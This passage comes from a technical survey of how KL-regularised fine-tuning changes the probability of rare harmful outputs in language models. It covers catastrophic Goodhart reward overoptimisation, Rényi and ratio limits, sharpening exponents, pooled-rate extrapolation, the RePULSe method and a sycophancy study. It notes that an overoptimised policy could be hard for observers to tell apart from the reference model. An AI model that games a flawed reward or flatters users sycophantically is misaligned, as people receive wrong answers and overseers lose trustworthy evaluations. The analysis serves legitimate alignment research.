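If rewards are unbounded, a small KL divergence may not limit even the average reward. The relevant tail here is that of the reward scores for the reference model's responses, meaning how quickly the chance of a score above t falls as t grows. The distribution is heavy-tailed if this chance eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0. Power laws are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

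Kwa and colleagues proved that if the reward scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, then for any target M and any ε above zero, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference model below ε. They write the reward as the sum of a true value and an error. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true value is light-tailed, then as the divergence shrinks to zero, the average true value returns to the reference model's level while the average reward can grow without limit. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

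The proof builds such policies directly:

1. Choose a high threshold t, and let F(t) be the reference model's chance of scoring above it.
2. Raise that chance to c/t for some constant c. Scale all responses above t by one factor and all responses below it by another.
3. The average reward rises by at least about c, because a fraction c/t of responses now score more than t.
4. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) · ln(1/F(t)). For a heavy tail, ln(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost approaches zero as t increases.

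Scaling all the probabilities in a group by the same factor leaves the proportions within that group unchanged, so the divergence between the two models equals the divergence between two coins, as in the bound above. The construction also works for a language model because the reward depends only on the finished text, and next-token probabilities can reproduce any distribution over finished texts.

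With c = 10, the average reward rises by at least about 10 points in each row below. The third column assumes that the reference model's chance of scoring above t is t⁻³, and the fourth assumes it is e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | KL cost, heavy tail (nats) | KL cost, light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 10 |
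| 1 billion | 1 in 100 million | 0.0000004 | 10 |

With the light tail, the required divergence stays near 10 nats because extreme scores are so improbable that making them even slightly likely takes a large divergence. Kwa and colleagues show more generally that a small divergence can change the average of a light-tailed quantity only slightly. They also show that if error and true value are light-tailed and independent, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the true value of the optimal policy without bound. Because the two are independent and the weight exp((value + error)/β) is a product of one factor for each, the tilt raises the true value exactly as it would without error.

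Errors in a reward model are unlikely to be independent of quality, and light tails alone do not help much. Kwa and colleagues construct a counterexample in which the true value follows a standard normal distribution and only responses with values between −1 and 1 have errors. These errors are normally distributed with mean zero and a larger spread than the true values. Almost all of the highest scores come from this mediocre group, so selecting for them never yields an average value much above 1. The misjudged harmful responses in the earlier table are another example, because strong optimisation made them more common even though their rewards never exceeded +2.

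The theorem shows that bad policies exist near the reference model, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues expect that reward and divergence would more likely grow together in ordinary penalised training. They also note that a model with a finite context window has finitely many outputs, so its rewards are bounded and their distribution can only resemble a heavy-tailed one over the range that matters. The public reward models they tested looked mostly light-tailed.

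In an online discussion of the result, a commenter questioned whether such a policy could go unnoticed, because a model normally has to produce extreme responses during training to learn them, and scores high enough to change the policy should stand out as outliers. The researchers had written that an observer who saw only the policy's actions might find it impossible to tell the policy from the reference model. They changed "impossible" to "difficult" and replied that they worried mainly about future training that generalises better to unseen situations or is harder for people to inspect.

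The numbers support the commenter's claim for current methods. In the second row of the table, the reference model scores above one million once in 10¹⁸ responses, so an algorithm that learns from its own samples would almost certainly never sample one. The risk is greater when a model can predict which responses would score highly without having tried them. Checking a log of rewards would also catch only harmful responses with extreme scores, and would miss one mistakenly scored +2 where good answers also score +2.

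### Limiting probability ratios

A stricter approach is to limit the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) itself. If the ratio never exceeds C, the probability of harm q is at most C times its probability p under the reference model. Best-of-N sampling satisfies this limit with C = N. The policy with the highest average reward under the limit puts all its probability on the top-scoring 1/C of the reference model's outputs and keeps their relative probabilities. This is known as quantilisation.

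Rényi divergences lie between the KL divergence and a cap. For an order α above 1, the definition is

D_α(π ‖ π_ref) = ln[ Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · (π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))^α ] / (α − 1)

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio of fine-tuned to original probability as α goes to infinity. Because its formula raises these ratios to a power, it is sensitive to a few very large ones. Raising the probability of harm from one in a million to one in a thousand requires a KL divergence of 0.006 nats, but a Rényi divergence of 0.69 nats at order 2 and 6.9 nats at infinite order.

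The guarantee for a rare event follows from the definition. Merging responses cannot increase a Rényi divergence, and the harmful group alone adds p · (q/p)^α to the sum. If D is the limit in nats, then

q ≤ (p · e^D)^((α−1)/α)

The Rényi divergence of order 2 equals ln(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence, so the bound becomes √((1 + χ²) · p). This bound also follows from a lemma in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026). These Rényi bounds leave out the harmless responses' contribution to the sum, so they are somewhat higher than the maximum possible harm probability. The table shows the maximum under each kind of limit when both harmful and harmless responses are counted.

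| Quantity limited | p = 10⁻⁶, limit 1 nat | p = 10⁻⁹, limit 1 nat | p = 10⁻⁶, limit 6.76 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.095 | 0.059 | 0.54 |
| Rényi, order 2 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.029 |
| Rényi, order 4 | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Largest ratio | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ |

The rows do not restrict training equally, because a limit of one nat leaves much less room for training at a higher order. The largest log-ratio is always at least the KL divergence, so a ratio cap would have to be at least 860 to allow the DPO-tuned GPT-2, and above 10²⁶ to allow a model 60 nats from its reference. Ratio caps give strong protection against rare harms only if the tuned model stays much closer to the reference model than it did in these runs.

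Rényi limits also change which responses survive. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* derives the policy with the highest average reward under such a limit. Unless the limit is loose enough to put all the probability on the top-scoring responses, the optimum is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · max(r(x, y) − t, 0)^(1/(α−1))

where the limit determines the threshold t. At order 2, a response's weight grows in proportion to its reward above the threshold, instead of exponentially with its reward. Every response that scores below t gets a probability of zero, which removes recognised harm completely but also removes acceptable answers with mediocre scores.

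In the earlier example with misjudged harm, tilting at β = 0.25 raised the harm probability from 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻³, at a KL divergence of about 0.021 nats. If the order-2 Rényi divergence were limited to the same number of nats, the policy with the highest expected reward would have a harm probability of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. This is a twentieth of the probability under tilting, but still above the reference model's because the misjudged responses receive higher reward.

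The same paper proves that a Rényi limit prevents the unbounded reward inflation of catastrophic Goodhart for many heavy-tailed rewards, namely those whose chance of exceeding t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/s)^θ) for some scale s and some positive θ. At a fixed limit D, the average reward can rise by at most C₁(D + C₂)^(1/θ) + C₃, where C₁, C₂ and C₃ are constants. Heavier tails have a smaller θ and so a weaker bound. The result does not show that the true value improves. The bound also does not shrink to zero as D does, and the paper leaves open how much its constants could be tightened.

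*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) uses the chi-squared divergence to guard against errors in a reward learned from limited data. It proves that KL regularisation is too weak for this and proposes a one-line change to DPO that adds a chi-squared penalty. The amount of preference data the method needs to match a given policy π depends on the average of π/π_ref over that policy's outputs, which equals 1 + χ². Methods without this protection can need enough data to cover every policy that training might consider. The guarantee concerns average true reward, so a policy that meets it could still produce a very rare catastrophe.

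A limit on ratios is also hard to verify, because developers estimate the divergence from samples that may not include the responses with the largest ratios. If the probability of a harmful response has risen from one in a million to one in a thousand, 500 samples from the tuned model have a 61% chance of containing no harmful response. If they contain none, the estimated divergence would be close to zero at every order, although the true value at order 2 is 0.69 nats.

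## When one sharpening exponent can describe the change

A bound limits how common a harmful output can become but does not predict how common it will be. Prediction would be easy if fine-tuning only sharpened the reference model, making likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer by a fixed rule. A researcher could then fit one exponent on a few prompts and use it to convert any harm probability measured on the reference model into the probability for the fine-tuned model. The optimum of KL-regularised training follows such a rule only for one special kind of reward. Even then, the same exponent can make harm thousands of times rarer on one prompt and more common on another.

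### Three meanings of sharpening

Researchers use the word "sharpening" for a stronger response to reward, for a power applied to whole responses, and for a lower sampling temperature.

The tilt strength, 1/β, sets how strongly the optimum responds to reward. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, relate it to raters' preferences. If a fraction s of raters prefer response y to its only alternative, and the reward model learns this preference exactly, the optimal probability of y is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · s^(1/β). They put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which raises s to a power between 10 and 100. If two responses start out equally likely, 80% of raters prefer one of them, and β = 0.1, the preferred response ends up with a probability of 99.9999%. The reference probabilities enter only to the first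 power. If the reference model had favoured the other response by 99 to 1, the final odds would be 99 times lower, about 10,600 to 1 instead of a million to 1.

The sharpening exponent γ acts on the reference probabilities themselves and involves no reward:

π_γ(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)^γ / Σ_y′ π_ref(y′|x)^γ

This is the power distribution. It raises the probability ratio between any two responses to the power γ, so their order by probability never changes.

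Sampling at temperature τ raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ and renormalises before drawing each token. A temperature of 1/2 therefore gives different results from applying an exponent of 2 to the probability of the whole response. *Sharpen Without Search* (Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two-token responses made from the tokens a and b. The first token is a with probability 0.6. After a, the next token is a with probability 0.9. After b, both tokens are equally likely.

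| | aa | ab | ba | bb | All responses starting with b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Exponent γ = 2 | 0.777 | 0.010 | 0.107 | 0.107 | 0.213 |
| Temperature 1/2 | 0.684 | 0.008 | 0.154 | 0.154 | 0.308 |

At the first step, the effect of temperature depends only on the probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The exponent also lowers the probability of b because the second token is uncertain after b. No single response that starts with b is therefore very likely, and squaring shrinks small probabilities the most.

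Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give the exact size of this gap. It depends on the Rényi entropy of the continuations, which measures how widely the probability is spread. For a distribution P, the Rényi entropy of order γ is

H_γ(P) = ln[Σ P^γ] / (1 − γ)

N = exp(H_γ) is an effective number of continuations. It is 2 after b and about 1.22 after a. The odds of a against b under the exponent equal the odds under the matching temperature multiplied by (N_b/N_a)^(γ−1). In the example, that factor is 1.64, which raises the odds from 2.25 under the temperature to 3.69 under the exponent.

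For rare harms the gap can be very large. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" once in 1,000 samples and then always gives dangerous instructions, and otherwise begins with "I" and refuses. Sampling each token at temperature 1/2 lowers the chance of "Sure" to about one in a million, whatever follows. If there is only one refusal and the instructions are spread evenly over 1,000 versions, applying an exponent of 2 to whole-response probabilities lowers the harm probability to about one in a billion. But if the refusals are spread evenly over a million wordings and the instructions have only one, the same exponent raises the harm probability to about 50%, because the dangerous text was already the model's single most likely response.

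Average performance can hide such differences. Tomihari and Sato tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 competition problems. It answered 50.8% correctly at temperature 1, 68.3% at temperature 0.25, and 71.4% with approximate samples from the power distribution with γ = 4. The samples are approximate because computing the exact distribution requires summing over every possible response.

### The reward that produces an exact power

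For the tilted distribution to equal π_γ on every prompt, the reward must have a particular form:

r(x, y) = β(γ − 1) · ln π_ref(y|x) + c(x)

where c(x) may differ between prompts but not between responses to the same prompt. The condition covers every response that the reference model can produce.

This reward is sufficient. Dividing it by β and exponentiating gives π_ref(y|x)^(γ−1) times a factor that is the same for all responses. Multiplying by π_ref(y|x) gives π_ref(y|x)^γ times that factor, which renormalising removes.

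To see that no other reward works, take the logarithm of the tilted distribution:

ln π*(y|x) = ln π_ref(y|x) + r(x, y)/β − ln Z(x)

If π* is also the power distribution, then ln π*(y|x) = γ · ln π_ref(y|x) − ln S(x), where S(x) is the sum of the powered probabilities. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β(γ − 1) · ln π_ref(y|x) + β · [ln Z(x) − ln S(x)]

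The last term does not depend on y, so it is the constant c(x).

One kind of training meets this condition by design. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) studied sharpening, in which a model improves without outside feedback by using its own log-probability for a response as the reward. Tomihari and Sato show that the optimum for this reward is exactly the power distribution with γ = 1 + 1/β, where β is the KL coefficient. The exponent is therefore 2 when β = 1 and 4 when β = 1/3.

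The condition requires equal rewards for any two responses to the same prompt that are equally likely under the reference model. Safety training is meant to reward a refusal more than an equally likely set of bomb-making instructions, and such a reward breaks the condition. The condition also implies a steep penalty on length. If each token has a probability of one half, a 400-token response has a log-probability 139 nats lower than a 200-token one. With β = 0.1 and γ = 2, its reward would have to be 13.9 points lower.

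The condition is also useful when training does not reach the optimum. Any tuned model is the exact optimum for an implicit reward, β · ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], as long as it gives nonzero probability to every response the reference model can produce. A single exponent describes the tuned model only if this implicit reward has the required form. A researcher can test this by finding harmful and harmless responses to the same prompt that have equal probability under the reference model. If a single exponent applies, their probabilities will still be equal after tuning.

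A developer can also set an exponent deliberately. The KL penalty combines a term that rewards varied output with one that keeps the output likely under the reference model, and Slocum and colleagues weight the two separately. With a weight of η on variety and the other weight left at β, the optimum is the ordinary tilted distribution raised to the power β/η and renormalised. They set η larger than β to make tuned models more varied. Under this formula, setting η = 2β takes the square root of each probability before renormalising, so a harmful response with a probability of one in a million, beside one dominant refusal, would rise to about one in a thousand.

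### How a taste for typical text adds an exponent

Ordinary preference data can produce part of the required reward. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the log-probability under a base model as a measure of how typical a response is, and write the reward as

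r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · ln π_ref(y|x) + ε(x)

where r_true is the real usefulness of the response, α is the strength of the bias, and ε depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the tilted distribution gives

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

The algebra is correct, but it yields both a power and a tilt, so the power alone describes the change only among responses of equal true usefulness. Zhang and colleagues use the result to explain why tuned models tell the same few jokes. Many jokes are about equally good, so typicality determines which ones the model favours. Harmful answers and refusals are not equally good in this sense if the reward reflects safety at all. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) also keeps the power and the tilt separate, using a target that multiplies a power of the base model by an exponential of the task reward.

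To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used a public dataset in which raters had scored correctness and helpfulness separately. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. The response that was more typical under Llama 3.1 405B Base tended to get the higher helpfulness score, with an estimated α of 0.57. With a different base model, the estimate was 0.65. Some of this preference may reflect clearer writing, since equally correct responses can differ in quality. In four further datasets, the preferred response was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance, but most of these datasets had no separate correctness scores to control for.

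These estimates have to be divided by the number of tokens in the response before they are used in the formula for γ, because the regression used the average log-probability per token and the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For a response of T tokens, the exponent is therefore 1 + α/(βT). With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, this is 1.03 for a 200-token response and 1.29 for a 20-token one, whereas leaving out the division would give 6.7. A preference for high average log-probability per token therefore sharpens long responses only slightly, and no single exponent applies even to one prompt if its responses differ in length.

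### The same exponent on three prompts

Suppose that the special condition does hold, with γ = 2 for every prompt. The harm probability still changes by very different factors:

| Responses under the reference model | Harm probability before | Harm probability after |
|---|---|---|
| One harmful response at 0.01, a refusal at 0.5, and 49 other harmless responses at 0.01 each | 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
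| The same harmless responses, with the harmful 0.01 spread evenly over 100 responses | 0.01 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| One harmful response at 0.6 and one harmless response at 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.69 |

On the first prompt, the harmful response contributes 0.01² = 0.0001 to a total of 0.255. On the second, each of the 100 harmful responses has a probability of 0.0001, so together they contribute a millionth. The chance of a harmful response is the same on both prompts before tuning, but differs by a factor of 100 afterwards. On the third prompt, the harmful response was already the more likely of the two, so sharpening makes it even more likely.

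All three results follow from one formula. Let p be the reference model's harm probability and q the probability after sharpening. Let N₁ be the effective number of harmful responses and N₀ the effective number of harmless ones, each computed from the Rényi entropy of order γ within its group. Then

q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^γ · (N₀/N₁)^(γ−1)

Sharpening raises the odds of harm to the power γ only if harmful and harmless responses are equally spread out. This condition matters a great deal because responses can be worded in so many ways. If the harmful responses have 10 nats more Rényi entropy than the harmless ones, sharpening with γ = 2 makes the odds of harm about 22,000 times lower than the power rule predicts. If they have 10 nats less, the odds are about 22,000 times higher.

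Tomihari and Sato show that the earlier covariance rule for rewards holds here with γ in place of 1/β and ln π_ref in place of the reward. The harm probability therefore falls only while harmful responses have a lower average log-probability than harmless ones. Log-probability measures how predictable a response is, and a short, formulaic harmful answer can be more predictable than a careful refusal.

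A single number can also describe the change when the reward gap is constant. If every harmful response scores the same amount below every harmless response, on every prompt, the tilt divides all odds of harm by the same factor. One measurement cannot distinguish this rule from an exponent, as the following table shows. The table is for the case where harmful and harmless responses are equally spread out, and it uses a factor of 99 so that the two rules agree at a starting probability of 0.01.

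| Harm probability before | After dividing the odds by 99 | After squaring the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻¹² |
| 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.6 | 0.015 | 0.69 |

A researcher who fitted the wrong rule to a harm with probability 0.01 could misestimate the probability of a one-in-a-million harm by a factor of 10,000. Squaring the odds also raises probabilities above one half and lowers those below it, while a constant gap moves them all in the same direction. Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, found that post-training pushed success rates on individual tasks towards both 0 and 1, which a constant gap cannot explain. But movement in both directions does not require a common exponent, and Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found that one exponent fitted chess models only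 moderately well, with slopes that varied substantially between positions.

How researchers fit an exponent also limits what they can learn from it about rare outputs. Potraghloo and colleagues trained models towards a power distribution with γ = 4 and then measured how much sharper the models had become. For each context, meaning a prompt and a partial answer, they plotted the trained model's log-probabilities for the 200 likeliest next tokens against the original model's and took the slope. They weighted the fit by the original probabilities so that the near-zero tail would not dominate it. In the most strongly sharpened model, the median slope was 2.02 on answers it had written itself but only 1.21 on answers by the original model. Such a slope describes common next tokens in one kind of text, not the exponent on whole responses, and the rarest tokens barely affect it because of the weighting.

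### Why pooled rates mislead

Evaluators often report one harm rate for a whole set of prompts. Combining prompts adds another error, even if each prompt follows a simple rule.

Consider two equally large groups of prompts that both start with a harm rate of 0.1. As tuning strength rises from 0 to 1, the rate falls by two powers of ten in the first group and by eight in the second. Each group's rate is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The pooled rate at strength t is

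P(t) = 0.05 · (10^(−2t) + 10^(−8t))

The rate is 0.1 at strength 0 and about 0.0163 at strength 0.25. A straight line through the logarithms of these two values predicts a rate of about 7 × 10⁻⁵ at strength 1. The true rate is 5 × 10⁻⁴, about seven times as high.

The line fails because the first group soon accounts for nearly all the harm. The slope of the pooled log-rate is the average of the two groups' slopes, weighted by each group's share of the remaining harm. At strength 0 the shares are equal, and the pooled rate is falling at five powers of ten per unit of strength. At 0.25 the first group produces 97% of the harm, and the decline has slowed to 2.2 powers of ten per unit. By strength 1 the decline is almost exactly 2.

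The pooled log-rate is convex here because its slope keeps rising, from −5 towards −2. With natural logarithms, its second derivative equals the variance of the groups' slopes under the same weights. A variance is never negative, so the pooled log-rate is convex for any number of groups whose own log-rates are straight lines, and it curves whenever their slopes differ. A line through two points on such a curve lies below the curve everywhere beyond them, so extrapolating to stronger tuning underestimates the rate of harmful outputs. If the groups' own log-rates bend downwards, as they can when harm starts close to certain, the pooled curve need not be convex and extrapolation can overestimate the rate instead.

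Measuring at higher strengths reduces the error in this example. A line through the rates at 0.5 and 0.75 predicts the rate at 1 to within 0.1%. But the line stops being accurate once most of the harm comes from a smaller group of prompts that respond less to tuning. Suppose that one prompt in 10,000 keeps its harm rate of 0.1 however strong the tuning is. At strength 0.5 these prompts produce about 0.2% of all harm, too little to affect the fit. At strength 3 they produce nearly all of it, and the true rate is about 200 times the predicted rate. Later work on fitted extrapolation lines has to deal with such groups, which may be too small to appear in the test set.

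Pooling prompts also distorts the exponent when every prompt shares the same one. Suppose half the prompts have a harm probability of 0.1 and half have 0.0001, and fine-tuning squares both probabilities. The average falls from about 0.05 to 0.005. Estimating the exponent from these averages gives about 1.77 instead of 2, because the average of the squares is larger than the square of the average.

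### What a per-prompt description needs

An accurate prediction starts from the harm probability of each prompt under the reference model and then needs the mean reward gap Δ on that prompt. The earlier estimate for weak optimisation, Δ/β, also needs a correction for how widely rewards vary:

change in log-odds ≈ Δ/β + (V₁ − V₀)/(2β²)

Here V₁ and V₀ are the variances of the reward within the harmful and harmless groups under the reference model. The spread can matter as much as the gap. If harmful responses average 4 points below harmless ones and rewards don't vary within either group, tuning at β = 0.25 divides the odds of harm by about 9 million. If the rewards of harmful responses instead follow a normal distribution with the same mean and a standard deviation of 1, the factor is only about 3,000.

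Mean and variance are still not enough if a few harmful responses have unusual rewards. In the earlier example, where 1% of harmful responses scored +2, the approximation is about 10% too low at β = 2 but too low by a factor of four at β = 1. Predicting that case requires knowing the upper tail of the harmful responses' reward scores.

If raters' taste for typical text adds an exponent, the prediction also needs to know how the harmful probability is divided among individual responses. The formula for the odds then combines both effects:

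q/(1 − q) = [p/(1 − p)]^γ · (N₀/N₁)^(γ−1) · (m₁/m₀)

where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r_true/β) over harmful and harmless responses, now taken under the power distribution. With γ = 1 this reduces to the ordinary tilt, and with equal true rewards it reduces to pure sharpening. Two prompts with the same starting harm probability can differ in every other term.

The overall rate is the average of the predicted probabilities, not of their logarithms. In the example with two groups, the harm rates at full strength are one in a thousand and one in a billion. Averaging the logarithms gives one in a million, 500 times lower than the rate users would experience.

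## What training experiments show about rare outputs

The formulas for the KL-regularised optimum describe the result of ideal training. Actual training uses a limited number of sampled responses or labelled pairs, which may not include a rare harmful response. Experiments on small models show how this affects the outcome, and some also test the theory's predictions about rewards.

### Why training stops reducing rare harms

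Reinforcement learning for language models usually follows a policy gradient, which raises the log-probability of sampled responses that score above a baseline and lowers it for those that score below. The baseline is often the average score of the other responses to the same prompt.

An output with a probability of one in a million has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100,000 samples. If it never appears, training reduces its probability only indirectly, as *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* points out. Other responses may gain probability at its expense, or the network may generalise from penalties on similar responses.

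This gap widens as training succeeds. Suppose a model chooses between one harmful and one harmless response, with a separate adjustable parameter for each. If the harmless response scores Δ higher and there is no KL penalty, following the average gradient lowers the harm probability p at a rate of about 2Δp². So 1/p grows at a roughly constant rate, and going from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ takes a hundred times as long as going from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴. At the tilted optimum in the same example, however, the log-odds of harm fall in proportion to 1/β. The number of training steps is therefore a poor substitute for the tilt strength in any formula that predicts harm.

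### Searching for low-reward outputs

The same paper proposes a method called RePULSe, which trains a second model to find the outputs that ordinary sampling misses. Each training step has four parts:

1. The method defines a target distribution proportional to π(y|x) · exp(−c · r(x, y)), where π is the current model and c is a positive constant. This is a tilt with the sign of the reward reversed. It favours responses that score badly but that the model might still produce.
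2. The second model, called the proposal model, generates responses. It learns to imitate the target under a loss that penalises it for missing any kind of low-reward response.
3. Each response receives a weight proportional to its target probability divided by its probability under the proposal model. This correction is called importance sampling, and it makes the weighted responses approximate draws from the target.
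4. Training lowers the log-probability of these weighted responses under the main model. It also applies an ordinary policy-gradient update to the main model's own samples.

An earlier version of RePULSe used a policy gradient for the low-reward samples too. This raised the probability of the least bad ones, and the main model quickly learned to write poor responses. RePULSe now lowers the probability of all the low-reward samples.

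The first test was small enough for the researchers to calculate the probability of a bad output exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a", with answers of at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an answer counted as bad if it contained any of 19 tokens, mostly swear words. Without a KL penalty, PPO and RLOO, a simpler policy-gradient method, cut the probability of a bad answer quickly at first but then reduced it little further. Under RePULSe the probability kept falling and ended much lower, while the average reward was nearly the same for all methods.

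Models with equal average reward did not always write good answers. Without a KL penalty, the tuned model wrote phrases such as "member member", which the classifier scored as harmless, while with a KL coefficient of 10 it wrote ordinary phrases such as "world leader". RePULSe still produced fewer bad answers than a policy gradient with an extra penalty on low rewards, at a similar average return (reward minus the KL penalty).

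The researchers then trained two larger models on 20,000 prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary:

| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | DeBERTa-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Longest response | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| KL coefficient β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| Definition of a bad output | Reward below −5 | Reward below −7 |
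| Runs per configuration | 10 | 5 |
| Test responses per run | 50,000 | 10,000 |

The experiments compared RePULSe with PPO, RLOO, RLOO plus an extra penalty on low rewards, and a version of RePULSe in which the main model served as its own proposal model. RePULSe needs about twice the computation per update because it samples from two models, so it made two passes over the prompts while the other methods made four. In the SmolLM runs, four passes produced 400,000 responses from the main model. An output with a probability of one in a million on every prompt has a 67% chance of never appearing among them.

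On prompts held out from training, RePULSe gave both models a higher average return than the alternatives did at the same bad-output rate, when that rate was at the low end of the range. Its advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates. It also seemed to make the models harder to attack with adversarial prompts, but that test used only ten prompts.

The bad outputs in these tests were uncommon, but not extremely rare. In a further comparison, the researchers looked at the worst 0.01% of SmolLM responses and the worst 0.3% of Llama responses. They chose these percentages to give rewards similar to those of the bad outputs, so bad outputs probably occurred at roughly these rates. At a rate of 0.01%, the 50,000 test responses from one SmolLM run would include about five bad outputs.

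By the earlier formula, removing a harm that has a 0.3% probability under the optimal policy loses only 0.006 reward points at β = 2. But in the experiments, putting too much weight on suppressing low-reward outputs lowered the average return too far. Most of that loss probably came from side effects on other responses, because all responses share the same parameters.

RePULSe's advantage also depended on training close to convergence, and the researchers chose fairly high KL coefficients to keep the compute for this manageable. With lower coefficients, four passes of the other methods beat two passes of RePULSe. A bigger difficulty for severe harms is that the proposal model must learn from samples, so it has little to learn from if the starting model almost never produces a bad output.

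The reward model also defined which responses counted as bad, so neither the training nor the test could detect harmful responses that it scored highly. In the earlier example, where the reward model scored 1% of harmful responses as excellent, RePULSe would suppress only the other 99%.

### Do reward gaps predict the change?

The covariance identity implies that weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common when responses that show it have a higher average reward than those that don't. Shapira and colleagues tested this on sycophancy. They took factual questions from benchmarks such as TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and added pressure towards a wrong answer. The user either tentatively suggested the wrong answer or disputed the model's first reply and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then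 scored them with public reward models.

Agreement had the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user disputed the first reply and was similar across benchmarks and reward models.

The researchers then divided the prompts by which group had the higher average reward and applied best-of-N sampling to an instruction-tuned model. As N increased, the selected answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and less sycophantic where it favoured correction. This partly follows from the method, because choosing the response with the highest reward tends to favour the group with the higher average reward. The result is still informative because the researchers had measured the reward gaps on responses that a different model wrote under instructions to agree or correct, and those gaps predicted how selection changed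 the answers of the sampled model, which had no such instructions.

The best-of-N test did not train any model, so for evidence about training, Shapira and colleagues compared the instruction-tuned model with an existing PPO-tuned version. The PPO-tuned version was more sycophantic across the full set of prompts. The share of prompts with a positive gap cannot explain this, because it was below half. The prompts that favoured agreement might have had larger gaps, or base rates of agreement closer to one half, where the same gap causes a larger change. Other differences between the two models might also have contributed.

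The same procedure moved the two groups of prompts in opposite directions, so a single factor on the odds cannot describe the effect of tuning. The results do not rule out a single sharpening exponent, because the experiment grouped prompts by reward gap rather than by how likely agreement was before tuning.

Sycophancy is common, but here it is a proxy for much rarer behaviour. If the reward is too high for 1% of the responses that show an unwanted behaviour, as in the earlier example, a sample of 64 such responses has a 53% chance of including none of the overrated ones. Best-of-N would also be hard to test on a one-in-a-million harm, because selecting the best of 100 responses can raise its probability to at most one in 10,000. Instructing a model to produce the harm would supply enough examples, but they might differ from those it produces without that instruction.

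### Measuring the tails of reward scores

The Goodhart theorem's result about small KL divergences applies only if reward scores have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts that Llama 2-chat had written at temperature 1.

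Kwa and colleagues judged the tails by comparing the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applying the Hill estimator, which calculates a tail index from the largest values. The estimate should stabilise if the tail follows a power law. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked approximately normal, as did Starling's scores on the Llama texts. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They included more high values than a normal distribution would, and one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a tuned language model is a more realistic starting point than random tokens.

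Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, but the best sequence found by the direct search scored only about 1.9 points above Llama 2-chat's average. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 points of average reward, with the 13 nats of KL divergence calculated earlier. Selecting the best of the model's ordinary responses would gain far more reward for the same divergence.

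Samples of this size reveal little about the most extreme scores. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, scores above 1,000 have a probability of one in a billion, so 16,000 texts would have only about a one in 60,000 chance of including even one. An evaluator could therefore easily miss the scores that matter most for the theorem. The search provides some evidence about these extreme scores, but a failed search does not prove that no higher score exists.

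Light-tailed rewards also do not guarantee light-tailed errors, because an error and the true value could both have heavy tails that cancel when added. Kwa and colleagues consider such cancellation unlikely.

### KL and Rényi penalties under artificial heavy tails

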